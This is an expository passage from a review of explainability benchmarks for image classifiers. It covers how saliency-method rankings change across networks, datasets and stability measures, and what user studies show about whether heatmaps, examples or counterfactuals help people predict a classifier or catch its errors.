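Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for most of the change in rankings between networks. Grad-CAM's pointing score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.70 on EfficientViT-B1 and 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2, where random points score 0.61. Grad-CAM++ fell from 0.97 to 0.44 and 0.56. Without these two methods, the correlation between the rankings on ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87, and the mean over all 28 pairs of networks rises from 0.35 to 0.60. The result therefore agrees with LATEC better than it appears to when all methods are included. Most methods keep much of their order,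 but the Grad-CAM family can drop from the top to the bottom.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention. EfficientViT still produces a 7 × 7 grid for Grad-CAM to use, but each cell draws on the entire image. In 20 images, feature strength varied about half as much across the grid as in Swin-B, whose attention stays within windows (a coefficient of variation of 0.29 against 0.56). Less variation gives Grad-CAM less information for locating the object. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing only the attention.

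The networks also differ in size, from about 9 to 88 million weights, and in other details of design, so Nishankar and colleagues make claims only about the direction of the failures. Small size is unlikely to have caused the worst failure, since EfficientViT-B2 has about 24 million weights, close to ResNet-50's 26 million. The researchers also used a single random seed, which matters for methods such as RISE and SmoothGrad that draw random masks or noise.

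### When boxes make every method look good

On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods scored at least 0.92 in the pointing game. With so many scores close to the maximum of 1, a few pictures can determine the ranking. The scores are high because the boxes are large and central, so any compact map that peaks near the middle gets a hit on almost every picture. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the energy score against the exact outline of the object. The table shows the results for Grad-CAM and VarGrad.

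| Network | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
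| Chance | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Grad-CAM's three perfect scores fall to between 0.51 and 0.60, and VarGrad matches or beats it on five of the eight networks. Part of this change comes from using a different score rather than from using the outline. A coarse blob that peaks on the bird but spills over its edges counts as a full hit in the pointing game but loses points in the energy score. Checking whether the peak falls inside the outline would have separated the two effects.

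Nishankar and colleagues scored six methods against both boxes and exact outlines. The rank correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was about −0.09 in both cases. The boxes exaggerated how good the Grad-CAM maps were, but they were not the reason the ranking failed to carry over between networks.

Faithfulness provided no usable ranking in the same benchmark. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the total attribution of random sets of pixels with the effect of removing them, stayed between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method and network. A statistical test found no evidence of a ranking that holds across networks ($p=0.57$). Nishankar and colleagues describe the values as noise because they vary by about 0.23 from picture to picture. But an average over 1,000 pictures would have a standard error of only 0.007, so some of the differences on individual networks may be real. Their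 procedure also took the absolute value of every attribution before comparing it with changes in the output that can be positive or negative, which could by itself weaken the correlation.

### Medical images and a different kind of training

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 methods on ImageNet and ten medical datasets, including CT scans, retina images and microscope slides. It used three networks: ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-B/32, and CLIP, which has the same transformer design but was trained to match images with captions. It ranked the methods on each of six measures of faithfulness, localisation and stability, then averaged each method's six ranks.

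For ResNet-50, an ImageNet ranking can be a poor guide to medical images. Grad-CAM had the best average rank on ImageNet (2.7) and the worst on CT scans (7.8), and the rank correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published averages, is −0.41. However, most of the CT averages are close together. Each method has 18 ranks, from three datasets and six measures, and 18 independent random ranks from 1 to 11 would average 6 with a standard deviation of about 0.75. Grad-CAM's poor result stands out from what chance would produce, but the order of most other methods does not. The medical tests also used different trained networks and enlarged low-resolution images, so the change in rankings may not be due only to the subject of the images.

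SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50 but second from last on ViT-B/32. The drop comes from the medical images, as SmoothGrad still ranked third on ImageNet with ViT-B/32. It therefore depends on the combination of network and dataset, which a summary by architecture alone would not show.

ViT-B/32 and CLIP share an architecture but were trained differently. Grad-CAM ranked first overall on ViT-B/32, while occlusion ranked first on CLIP. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM fell from first on ViT-B/32 to eighth on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that gradients suit CLIP less well because its training organises images by their captions instead of by class boundaries. They did not test this explanation separately, and the two networks also learned from different images. Still, knowing a network's architecture is not enough to decide whether a published ranking applies to it.

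### Stability depends on the disturbance and the software

A common measure of stability, max-sensitivity, takes the largest change in the map within a small distance $r$ of the picture, after rescaling the maps so that methods are comparable:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le r}\lVert a(x+\delta)-a(x)\rVert$$

If the disturbance changes the prediction, the map ought to change as well. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, therefore kept only pairs of pictures with the same predicted class. They tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP (another name for Expected Gradients) and LIME on four networks and three datasets. The disturbances were rotation by 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, brightening, noise and JPEG compression. Their combined score is

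$$\frac13\left(\mathrm{SSIM}+\frac{\rho+1}{2}+J\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two maps and $J$ is the overlap of their 100 highest values, divided by the number of positions in either set.

Grad-CAM had the highest score in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, and the order of the four methods was the same on each dataset. On ImageNet, the scores were 0.72 for Grad-CAM, 0.46 for Integrated Gradients, 0.43 for GradientSHAP and 0.33 for LIME. The middle term of the score understates Grad-CAM's lead because it gives two unrelated maps a value of 0.5. Its values of 0.60 for Integrated Gradients and 0.97 for Grad-CAM correspond to rank correlations of 0.21 and 0.93.

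This is the most consistent ranking in any of these benchmarks, but it is based on fewer disturbances than planned. On average, only 0.1 per cent of pairs kept their prediction after the shift, and about 1 per cent did after brightening or compression, so the comparison mainly involves noise and rotation. The published retention figures are also inconsistent, with an overall average of 63 per cent for ImageNet pairs, although the highest rates listed for the five disturbances average only 41 per cent. For COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave each network a new 80-class final layer without fine-tuning it, so the COCO maps do not explain a working classifier.

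If the goldfinch image is rotated by 15 degrees, a faithful map should rotate with it. Comparing the two maps pixel by pixel counts this as instability, and penalises a finely detailed map more than Grad-CAM's broad blob. Rotating the second map back before comparing the two would remove the problem.

In other benchmarks, Grad-CAM is not always the most stable method. In the tests by Nishankar and colleagues, its max-sensitivity was 0.27 on ResNet-50 but 1.19 and 1.70 on the two EfficientViTs, where RISE and SmoothGrad stayed at or below 0.30. On ViT-B/16, it was 1.94 with one software library and 0.27 when they repeated the test on 100 pictures with their own implementation, so the choice of software and layer changed the result sevenfold.

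The same repeat test showed how a mean can mislead. Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 had a median of 2.0 but a mean of 18.1, because some pictures had extremely high values, up to 523. Nishankar and colleagues give a reason based on the weight that Grad-CAM++ assigns to cell $(u,v)$ of a feature map $G$:

$$\alpha_{uv}=\frac{\partial^2 f_c/\partial G_{uv}^2}{2\,\partial^2 f_c/\partial G_{uv}^2+\sum_{s,t}G_{st}\,\partial^3 f_c/\partial G_{uv}^3}$$

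The terms in the denominator can cancel, and dividing by a number near zero produces an enormous weight. Grad-CAM averages first derivatives, without this division. The researchers argue that cancellation is more likely when every patch attends to every other. On Swin-B, where attention stays within windows, the two methods were indeed almost equally stable (0.204 and 0.206).

Occlusion gave the most suspicious result. Kowsar and colleagues measured a sensitivity of exactly zero on ResNet-50 and 0.47 on ViT-B/32. They explained the zero by the fixed positions of the sliding window, but the positions are equally fixed on ViT-B/32. Nishankar and colleagues measured 0.94 for occlusion on ResNet-50, which made it the third least stable of 11 methods. A sensitivity of exactly zero means that the map never changed, which suggests a fault in the calculation.

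Even the top-ranked method depends on how stability is defined. Klein and colleagues found Expected Gradients the most stable method for images on average. It came first on three measures that divide the change in the map by the change in the input, the output or the internal representation, but only seventh on max-sensitivity. Nishankar and colleagues found it significantly worse than RISE on max-sensitivity.

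### Finding out which change produced the gain

Benchmarks can also credit the wrong part of a method. Several recent versions of Integrated Gradients replace both the black baseline and the straight line from it. They start from a noise image produced by running an image generator backwards, and follow the generator's curved path to the photograph. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) separates the two changes by writing any such path as

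$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)\,x'+t\,x+\xi_t,\qquad \xi_0=\xi_1=0$$

where $x'$ is the baseline and $\xi_t$ is the bend. Since the attributions must add up to $f_c(x)-f_c(x')$, bending the path cannot change their total. It only moves credit from some pixels to others.

The experiments covered three datasets, two networks and nine measures. Straightening the path between the same end points preserved or improved the maps. Swapping the noise baselines at random between photographs improved the deletion score in every combination of dataset, network and generator, so matching each baseline to its own photograph did not help. A straight path from ordinary random noise, with no generator, matched or beat the two generator-based methods. Averaging over several such baselines ranked first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures and second on the other two.

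The generators would have looked worthwhile if they had been compared only with the black baseline. The result also agrees with other benchmarks. Expected Gradients, which also averages over baselines, came first for stability and second for faithfulness in LATEC's overall rankings for images, and a noise baseline did best among the methods for ordinary networks in the single-patch deletion test by Hesse and colleagues. These tests used different images, networks and measures, so replacing the black baseline is one of the better-supported choices for faithfulness. The evidence does not extend to localisation on every network, since GradientSHAP was well behind Grad-CAM in the pointing game on most of the transformers that Nishankar and colleagues tested.

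### What would make a ranking portable

A portable ranking needs differences that are large compared with the variation between networks. Nishankar and colleagues used a standard test in which two methods' average ranks over $N$ networks must differ by at least

$$\mathrm{CD}=q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

For $k=11$ methods, $q$ is 3.22 at the 5 per cent level, and eight networks give a critical difference of 5.34 ranks, so two methods can be distinguished only if they are almost half the table apart. Detecting a difference of two ranks would take about 57 networks, which would have to be a fair sample of the networks people use. Adding more photographs to a test on a single ResNet-50 does not reduce the number of networks needed.

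The comparison should also keep the details of each method constant or report how they vary. The number of samples for LIME, the layer for Grad-CAM, the treatment of negative values and the software can all change a method's rank. Every setting should include a random map and an object-shaped or central blob, so that readers can see whether a method outperforms an uninformative explanation. Where measures test different things, separate rankings for necessity and sufficiency would generalise better than an average, whose meaning depends on which measures the benchmark included.

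Knowing why a method works can justify applying a ranking to more cases than statistics alone can. Grad-CAM relies on a grid whose cells correspond to places in the image. A developer can check for this in a new network before running any benchmark, and can expect Grad-CAM to work poorly if each cell mixes information from the entire image. No similar condition is known for most differences in the tables, such as SmoothGrad's high rank on some medical images and low rank on others.

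Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a small benchmark for each new use instead of relying on a published list. In their ImageNet example, they began with 64 images and discarded measures that ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image (a Krippendorff's alpha below 0.3). They also dropped near-duplicate measures, then compared each method with a random map and the best methods with each other. Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most of the remaining measures but lost clearly on two, one that removes whole regions of the image and one that counts how many pixels must be removed before the prediction changes. A developer who cares about those two measures would choose DeepSHAP, although it needs more computation, while another developer with the same network and images could reasonably choose Grad-CAM.

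## Measuring whether explanations help people predict the classifier

Prediction studies directly measure whether people understand a classifier better after seeing explanations. Most of the tests described so far cannot show this because they need no people. In a prediction study, participants see images with the classifier's predictions and explanations of those predictions, then predict what the classifier will output for new images. If they do better than people who studied the same images without explanations, they have learned something about the classifier from the explanations.

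### Why the explanation has to disappear

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) gives the reasons for the main features of this design. People see the new images without explanations because an explanation can reveal the answer. If a method tinted every picture red for "husky" and blue for "wolf", people could predict perfectly without learning how the classifier tells the two apart.

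*One Explanation is Not Enough* (Shitole, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested structured attention graphs, keeping the explanation on the screen while people answered. These diagrams show several small regions of a photograph, each enough for a confident prediction, and how far the probability falls as patches are removed from them. Sixty engineering students saw two copies of the photograph with different parts covered and chose the one to which a VGG network would give the higher probability for the photograph's original class. With a graph, they got 8.6 of 10 questions right on average, compared with 5.3 with Grad-CAM and 5.4 with I-GOS, another attribution method; guessing would give 5. But the graph contains probabilities for partly covered versions of the same photograph, and clicking on an answer highlighted the relevant ones. The students could evidently read the graph, and a single heatmap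 gave them little of the information they needed. The result doesn't show whether they could have predicted the network's output for a different photograph.

Each person should see only one type of explanation, or none. People who study images first without maps and then with them have had more practice by the time they see the maps, and Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier study for always using this order. A control explanation is also necessary, because a coloured overlay may help simply by making people pay more attention. As their control, Colin and colleagues used a map of whatever stands out visually in the image, computed without the classifier.

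People also recognise most objects without help. If a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time, someone who ignores it and names the object correctly will predict 95 per cent of its outputs. For familiar animals, Colin and colleagues therefore chose images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so naming the animal would predict only 50 per cent of its outputs.

### A small gain on cats and horses

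In an early study of this kind, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 would detect a cat, or a horse, in each of 14 photographs. With each photograph, participants saw 12 training images that the network represented similarly: six in which it had correctly detected the animal, three in which it had missed it, and three in which it had detected an animal that was not there. Half the participants also saw LRP heatmaps beside these 12 images. All participants therefore had a kind of nearest-neighbour explanation, so the study measures what heatmaps add to it.

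Participants with maps predicted 60.7 per cent of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for those without ($p=0.045$), a gain of less than one photograph out of 14. Showing the network's class scores made no significant difference. The 14 photographs included six correct detections, four false ones and four misses, so someone who answered "yes" every time would have got ten right, or 71 per cent.

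People's mistakes came mostly from expecting the network to be right. They predicted a correct output in 67 per cent of cases, but it was correct in only 43 per cent. Their accuracy was 79 per cent for correct detections, 47 per cent for false detections and 37 per cent for misses. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the last two, 49 and 44 per cent. The two sets of figures are consistent if the higher ones cover only the people who saw maps. In that case, nearly all of the maps' benefit came from photographs that the network got wrong, particularly the misses. The study was not designed to test this, and Alqaraawi and colleagues draw no conclusions about separate types of outcome.

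The maps also changed what people noticed. When participants with maps said what they thought the network was sensitive to, 84 per cent of the features they mentioned were things a map can mark, such as legs or ears, compared with 55 per cent without maps. They mentioned colour and background less often. This helps if the network relies on legs, but it could mislead people about a network that depends on lighting or contrast. The study had no control explanation, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from closer attention to the examples.

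### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods on three tasks with 1,150 people recruited online, and analysed data from the 723 who passed a practice session, a quiz and attention checks. About 30 people saw each type of explanation in each task. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new ones, and did this three times. The first five images stayed available during the test so that the results would depend less on memory.

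The usefulness score compares their accuracy with that of people who saw no explanations. After $K$ studied images it is

$$U_K=\frac{P(\text{correct prediction after }K\text{ images with explanations})}{P(\text{correct prediction after }K\text{ images without them})}$$

One task used a network that had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. People who saw Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of its outputs in the three sessions, and people without explanations predicted 55.7, 66.2 and 62.9 per cent. Averaging the three ratios reproduces the published score:

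$$\frac13\left(\frac{77.6}{55.7}+\frac{85.7}{66.2}+\frac{84.1}{62.9}\right)=\frac{1.39+1.29+1.34}{3}\approx1.34$$

For the second task, the researchers chose two plant families that cannot be told apart by leaf outline, so untrained people would have to work out the network's strategy from details such as veins. The third task used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. The table gives the usefulness scores. An asterisk marks scores where people did significantly better with explanations than without them.

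| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The plain gradient, one of the two least useful methods for the huskies, was among the best for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the relevant features explains this. A snowy background fills much of the picture, and a gradient map shows it as scattered dots, while Grad-CAM marks it as one area. Leaf veins are too fine for Grad-CAM's coarse grid. SmoothGrad, which averages out some of the scatter, was the only method to give a significant benefit on both tasks.

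The results are stronger evidence that Grad-CAM lost its large advantage than that the ranking reversed. Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient by 17 percentage points on the huskies. On the leaves, the plain gradient led by two points, or about 14 answers out of 630, which could easily be chance.

The scores also cannot be compared between tasks without allowing for how well people did unaided. People averaged 75 per cent unaided on the leaves, so even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33, compared with about 1.62 on the huskies. The plain gradient achieved 39 per cent of the possible improvement on the leaves, and Grad-CAM achieved 54 per cent on the huskies.

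None of the methods gave a significant benefit on the foxes. This rules out a gain as large as Grad-CAM's on the huskies, but not a small one. With 630 answers per group, the difference between two groups has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, or more if some people are better at the task than others. The study could easily have missed a gain of five or six points, such as the one Alqaraawi and colleagues found.

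### Deletion scores and human predictions

A deletion test, which measures how faithful a map is to the classifier, does not appear to be a substitute for testing explanations with people. Colin and colleagues found only a weak relationship between a method's deletion score and its usefulness to people, and it was negative if anything. Insertion and a third faithfulness measure predicted usefulness no better. Some of the leading methods by deletion were among the least useful to people, which the researchers consider alarming.

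The evidence shows only that a good deletion score doesn't guarantee a useful map, not that making a map more faithful makes it less useful. Each task contributes six methods, and the fox task is uninformative because no method helped. With six points, a linear correlation must be stronger than 0.81 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a moderate correlation could have gone undetected.

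Colin and colleagues offer a different explanation for the failure on the foxes: an attribution map shows which regions influenced the network's output, but not which features in those regions did. This matters little when the marked regions look different in the two classes, as snow and grass do, but if the map marks ears that look similar in both classes, knowing the location is almost no help.

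To test this, they cut out the patches that each method marked most strongly and measured how alike the patches from the two classes looked, using an automatic measure that approximates human judgement. The similarity was between 0.24 and 0.31 for the huskies and wolves and between 0.38 and 0.41 for the foxes. They conclude that maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity, however faithful they are.

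The results for the leaves do not fit a simple similarity threshold. Integrated Gradients gave a significant benefit on them, although its patches had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any value for the foxes. Across the six methods, lower similarity went with greater usefulness almost perfectly on the huskies, but on the leaves the rank correlation, calculated from the published scores, is only about 0.3. The fox task also differed in more than similarity, because the researchers picked that pair for being confused by the network, and a network's confusions may follow no rule that a person could learn from 15 pictures. The study did not test whether an explanation of what the network had seen would have helped.

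### Satisfaction is a poor guide to performance

Asking people whether they like an explanation is easier than testing what they have learned from it. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, performance and mathematical measures in one experiment. Nearly 170 graduates in information and communication technology each saw one type of saliency map, made by Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME for a ResNet-50. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they studied three photographs with maps, estimated the network's accuracy on the class, and said which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

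Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Performance differed slightly, in favour of Grad-CAM.

| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating accuracy, percentage points | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Wrong answers about single photographs, per cent | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Mathematical measures on which the method came first, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

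Grad-CAM users were significantly better than both other groups at estimating the classifier's accuracy, but at predicting its response to single photographs they were significantly better only than LIME users. All three groups were fairly satisfied with the maps, although their predictions were wrong almost 40 per cent of the time and guesses would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. There was no group without explanations, so these results cannot show that any of the maps helped. Kares and colleagues also point out that the Grad-CAM maps lay over a clearly visible photograph, while LIME's photograph was faint and Guided Backpropagation had none behind it. The original photograph appeared above every map, but Grad-CAM users could still match the two more easily.

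The researchers then tested whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps had better mathematical scores. Of the 21 combinations of measure and method, 12 gave a significant relationship, but better scores went with better estimates in only five. Stable maps, for example, went with worse estimates in two of the groups. Deletion and the energy score against object boxes were the only measures whose significant relationships were all in the expected direction.

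Even those two are uncertain substitutes for a user study. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between classes, and everyone saw the same 12 classes. If one class happened to have unusual maps and an accuracy that was easy to guess, that coincidence would be repeated across the more than 50 people in each group and would look significant. Finding out whether the relationships hold would require more classes.

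### A plain grid of images is hard to beat

In the studies above, people without explanations still saw images with the classifier's outputs. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, made this baseline as strong as they could. They arranged 50 images in columns by the classifier's certainty, from very certain of one class to very certain of the other. Participants judged which properties of the images mattered to the classifier, rather than predicting its outputs.

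The images showed two invented animals made of blocks, called Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training images, colour and block shape were also linked to the class, while background and posture were not. The researchers checked what the trained network relied on by redrawing animals with a single property changed. Changing the leg position reversed 42 per cent of the network's predictions, compared with 7 per cent for colour and 4 per cent for block shape.

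Some participants saw counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the output to change. The classifier was a network that can run backwards. It turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $\varphi(x)$, and its score is $w^{\top}\varphi(x)+b$. The altered image

$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big)$$

therefore has a score that is higher by exactly $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$. Each row of pictures showed one animal changing gradually as $\alpha$ changed. Other participants saw concept explanations, in which a program finds recurring patterns in the network's internal activity and highlights where each one occurs in example images. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements by the 192 people whose answers the researchers kept, out of 240.

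| Property | Did it matter? | Grid of images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Yes | 86 | 100 | 46 |
| Colour | Yes | 59 | 82 | 32 |
| Block shape | Yes | 93 | 90 | 32 |
| Background | No | 96 | 79 | 19 |
| Posture | No | 70 | 71 | 32 |
| All five | | 81 | 85 | 32 |

Overall, counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid. They helped people recognise the importance of legs and colour, but made more of them believe that the background mattered. The altered images also changed the background faintly, by about a fifteenth as much as they changed leg position on the researchers' scale, and 12 of the 21 people who reported noticing this took it as evidence that the background mattered. Their inference had some basis, since changing the background reversed 2.6 per cent of the network's predictions. Sixt and colleagues count the background as irrelevant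 because the effect had no consistent direction.

The concept explanations made participants' answers much worse. Answering "relevant" to every question would have scored 60 per cent, nearly twice what this group achieved. Many participants expected a relevant property to be highlighted by itself, but colour, shape and posture all occupy the same pixels. One wrote that if the legs mattered, the system should have highlighted only the legs and spine. An attribution map would have the same problem with this dataset, although the study did not include one. The study's concepts were also only weakly correlated with the classifier's score (0.21 to 0.34), so more strongly correlated concepts might do less harm.

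### Real photographs against synthetic images

Example images also did well in a study of feature maps inside a network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared them with feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that a program adjusts until one feature map responds as strongly as possible. The example images were ordinary photographs that make the same feature map respond strongly. Participants looked at one kind of image or the other and then chose which of two new photographs would activate the feature map more.

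Participants were right 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with synthetic images. Neither figure was close to chance. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Only ten people took part in that experiment, but a second one with 23 participants found a larger gap, 91 to 72 per cent. Experts and lay people did equally well. When people saw a single reference image instead of nine strong and nine weak examples, the figures fell to 73 and 64 per cent.

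Part of the advantage may come from the test itself, because the new and reference photographs came from the same source and both produced extreme responses. If all the references show dogs' faces, a participant can pick the new photograph of a dog without knowing whether the feature map responds to eyes, fur or the whole head. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations mainly need to account for how a network responds to natural images. They chose extreme cases to measure the best performance people could achieve.

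The result does not apply directly to class predictions. In the study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people without heatmaps had 12 similar photographs with known outputs, but still predicted only 55 per cent of the network's answers correctly. That task used photographs with middling scores and included many of the network's errors. Example images may be enough to show what a feature map responds to most strongly, but they help much less with borderline cases.

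### Learning a classifier's rule from a scorecard

With a scorecard, people can read the rule instead of inferring it from examples. For one class of a ViT-B/16, *AtomEx* finds image parts that recur across photographs, gives points for each part that covers enough of the photograph, and predicts "yes" if the total reaches a threshold. Its school-bus card, for example, requires five points, some of which can come from a row of windows or a yellow panel.

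Thirty people studied the scorecards for three classes, each with six solved examples, and then predicted the classifier's answers for eight new photographs per class. Nobody told them which object each classifier was meant to detect. They were right 60.4 per cent of the time, significantly more often than by guessing. Applying the cards perfectly would have given 87.5 per cent, because the cards gave the wrong prediction for three of the 24 photographs. On those three, participants predicted the classifier's answer correctly only 30 per cent of the time. Participants' confidence was not significantly related to their accuracy.

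The score alone is not evidence that people learned the cards, because there was no group without them. A participant could also have got 21 of 24 right by ignoring the points, working out from the examples that the object was a school bus, and answering "yes" only to real school buses.

The look-alikes, pictures of other objects that resemble the target, can partly distinguish the two strategies. Participants said "yes" to about two thirds of the look-alikes that the card accepts and 47 per cent of those it rejects. This is consistent with the card influencing them, but the accepted look-alikes may also resemble the target more closely. A control group given the same solved examples without the points would distinguish these possibilities.

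## Measuring whether attribution maps or examples help people spot errors

Error-spotting studies test whether people can tell when a classifier is wrong. Participants see a photograph, the classifier's label and sometimes a heatmap or some training images, and then accept or reject the label. Colin and colleagues measured a different skill, predicting the classifier's outputs, and someone who can do that may still be unable to tell which outputs are wrong. An explanation can lower people's accuracy at spotting errors by making a wrong label look convincing.

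### Accepting or rejecting a label

Let $\pi$ be the share of the classifier's labels that are correct, $a$ the share of correct labels that people accept, and $r$ the share of wrong labels that they reject. Their accuracy is then

$$A=\pi a+(1-\pi)\,r$$

Someone who accepts every label has $a=1$ and $r=0$, and scores $\pi$. If a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time, a person who accepts 90 per cent of its correct labels and rejects half of its wrong ones scores 86 per cent, which is worse than the 90 per cent from accepting every label. Studies therefore need to include the classifier alone as a baseline. A program can also check labels, by accepting only those for which the classifier's confidence (the probability it gives the label) is above a threshold. If people with heatmaps cannot beat this rule, neither they nor the heatmaps add anything to the task.

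The other essential baseline is a group of people who see the label and the confidence but no explanation. Low confidence already warns of a possible error, and most people know roughly what a goldfinch looks like. Without this group, researchers would credit the explanation with gains that come from the confidence figure and people's own knowledge.

Researchers usually choose the images so that at least half the labels are wrong, because a realistic sample would contain few errors. This lowers $\pi$, so rejecting a label is correct more often in the test than it would be in practice.

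### Heatmaps against nearest neighbours

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports the first study of this kind on ImageNet with both baselines. The classifier was a ResNet-34. Of the 320 lay participants, 161 saw ImageNet pictures and 159 saw dog breeds. Each person judged 30 labels with one type of explanation or none. Everyone read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three typical training images of it before each question, so even the people without explanations had some examples.

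The attribution maps came from Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best keeps the class score high. A control heatmap came from a program that finds the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The nearest-neighbour explanation showed the three most similar training images from the predicted class. For each dataset, the researchers used 150 correctly classified photographs, 150 misclassified ones and 150 adversarial images, which contain faint noise designed to make the classifier fail. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

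| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Control heatmap | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours judged labels significantly more accurately than those shown Grad-CAM or the control heatmap, but the paper reports no significant advantage over showing confidence alone. Grad-CAM did no better than the control, so its information about this classifier did not help people judge the labels. On the dog images, people shown neighbours or extremal perturbation were significantly less accurate than those shown confidence alone. Two thirds of the labels were wrong in both tests, so rejecting every label would have scored 66.7 per cent, more than any group achieved on the dog images.

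Nguyen and colleagues suggest that neighbours help when they look visibly different from the image being classified. One picture of a bee-eater had the label "lorikeet", and its neighbours showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Heatmaps usually marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. For dogs, the neighbours often came from a breed that looked almost identical to the true one, and lay people could not tell the two apart.

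The researchers repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning experts. The six who used neighbours were right 76.7 per cent of the time (138 of 180 answers), and the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0 per cent of the time (102 of 150). Neighbours also did better among lay people, but with so few answers from experts, the difference between the two expert groups could be chance. With neighbours, the experts did about as well as lay people.

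### How neighbours can both hurt and help on dogs

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be on ordinary photographs. They had grouped the natural images by difficulty, and weighted people's accuracy in each group by how common such images are in the full dataset. On the dog images, people shown neighbours had the highest estimated accuracy, at 82.9 per cent, compared with about 76 per cent for those shown confidence alone. The table shows how the change arose. The accuracies on adversarial images are approximate, calculated from the published averages.

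| Dog images | Share of test | Share after weighting | Accuracy, confidence only | Accuracy, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, high confidence | 11 | 71 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Wrong label, low confidence | 11 | 3 | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| Medium confidence | 22 | 20 | 52.4 | 50.0 |
| Correct with low or wrong with high confidence | 22 | 6 | 45.3 | 39.6 |
| Adversarial | 33 | 0 | 68 | 58 |

Neighbours made people more willing to accept labels. For dog breeds, this helps people confirm correct labels but makes wrong ones harder to catch. On natural dog images, people accepted 73 per cent of labels with neighbours and 67 per cent with confidence alone. Neighbours helped only in the top row, where the labels were right and the classifier was confident, but that row makes up 71 per cent of ordinary dog photographs. The adversarial images account for most of the gap in the original test, and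 the weighted result excludes them, so each result is correct for its own mix of images.

The weighted result is also less certain than it looks, because the top row, which decides it, contains 50 photographs and little more than 100 answers per group.

The classifier alone, with the best threshold, scored 81.1 per cent on dogs, apparently below the 82.9 for people with neighbours. But this comparison is uneven, because the classifier's figure covers all the photographs, while the human figures leave out those with confidence between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. On the photographs that remain, the threshold rule gets every easy case right (the top two rows, 74.1 per cent of the total) and at least half of the medium ones, since otherwise another threshold would have done better. It would therefore have scored at least

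$$74.1+\tfrac12\times 20.2=84.2\text{ per cent}$$

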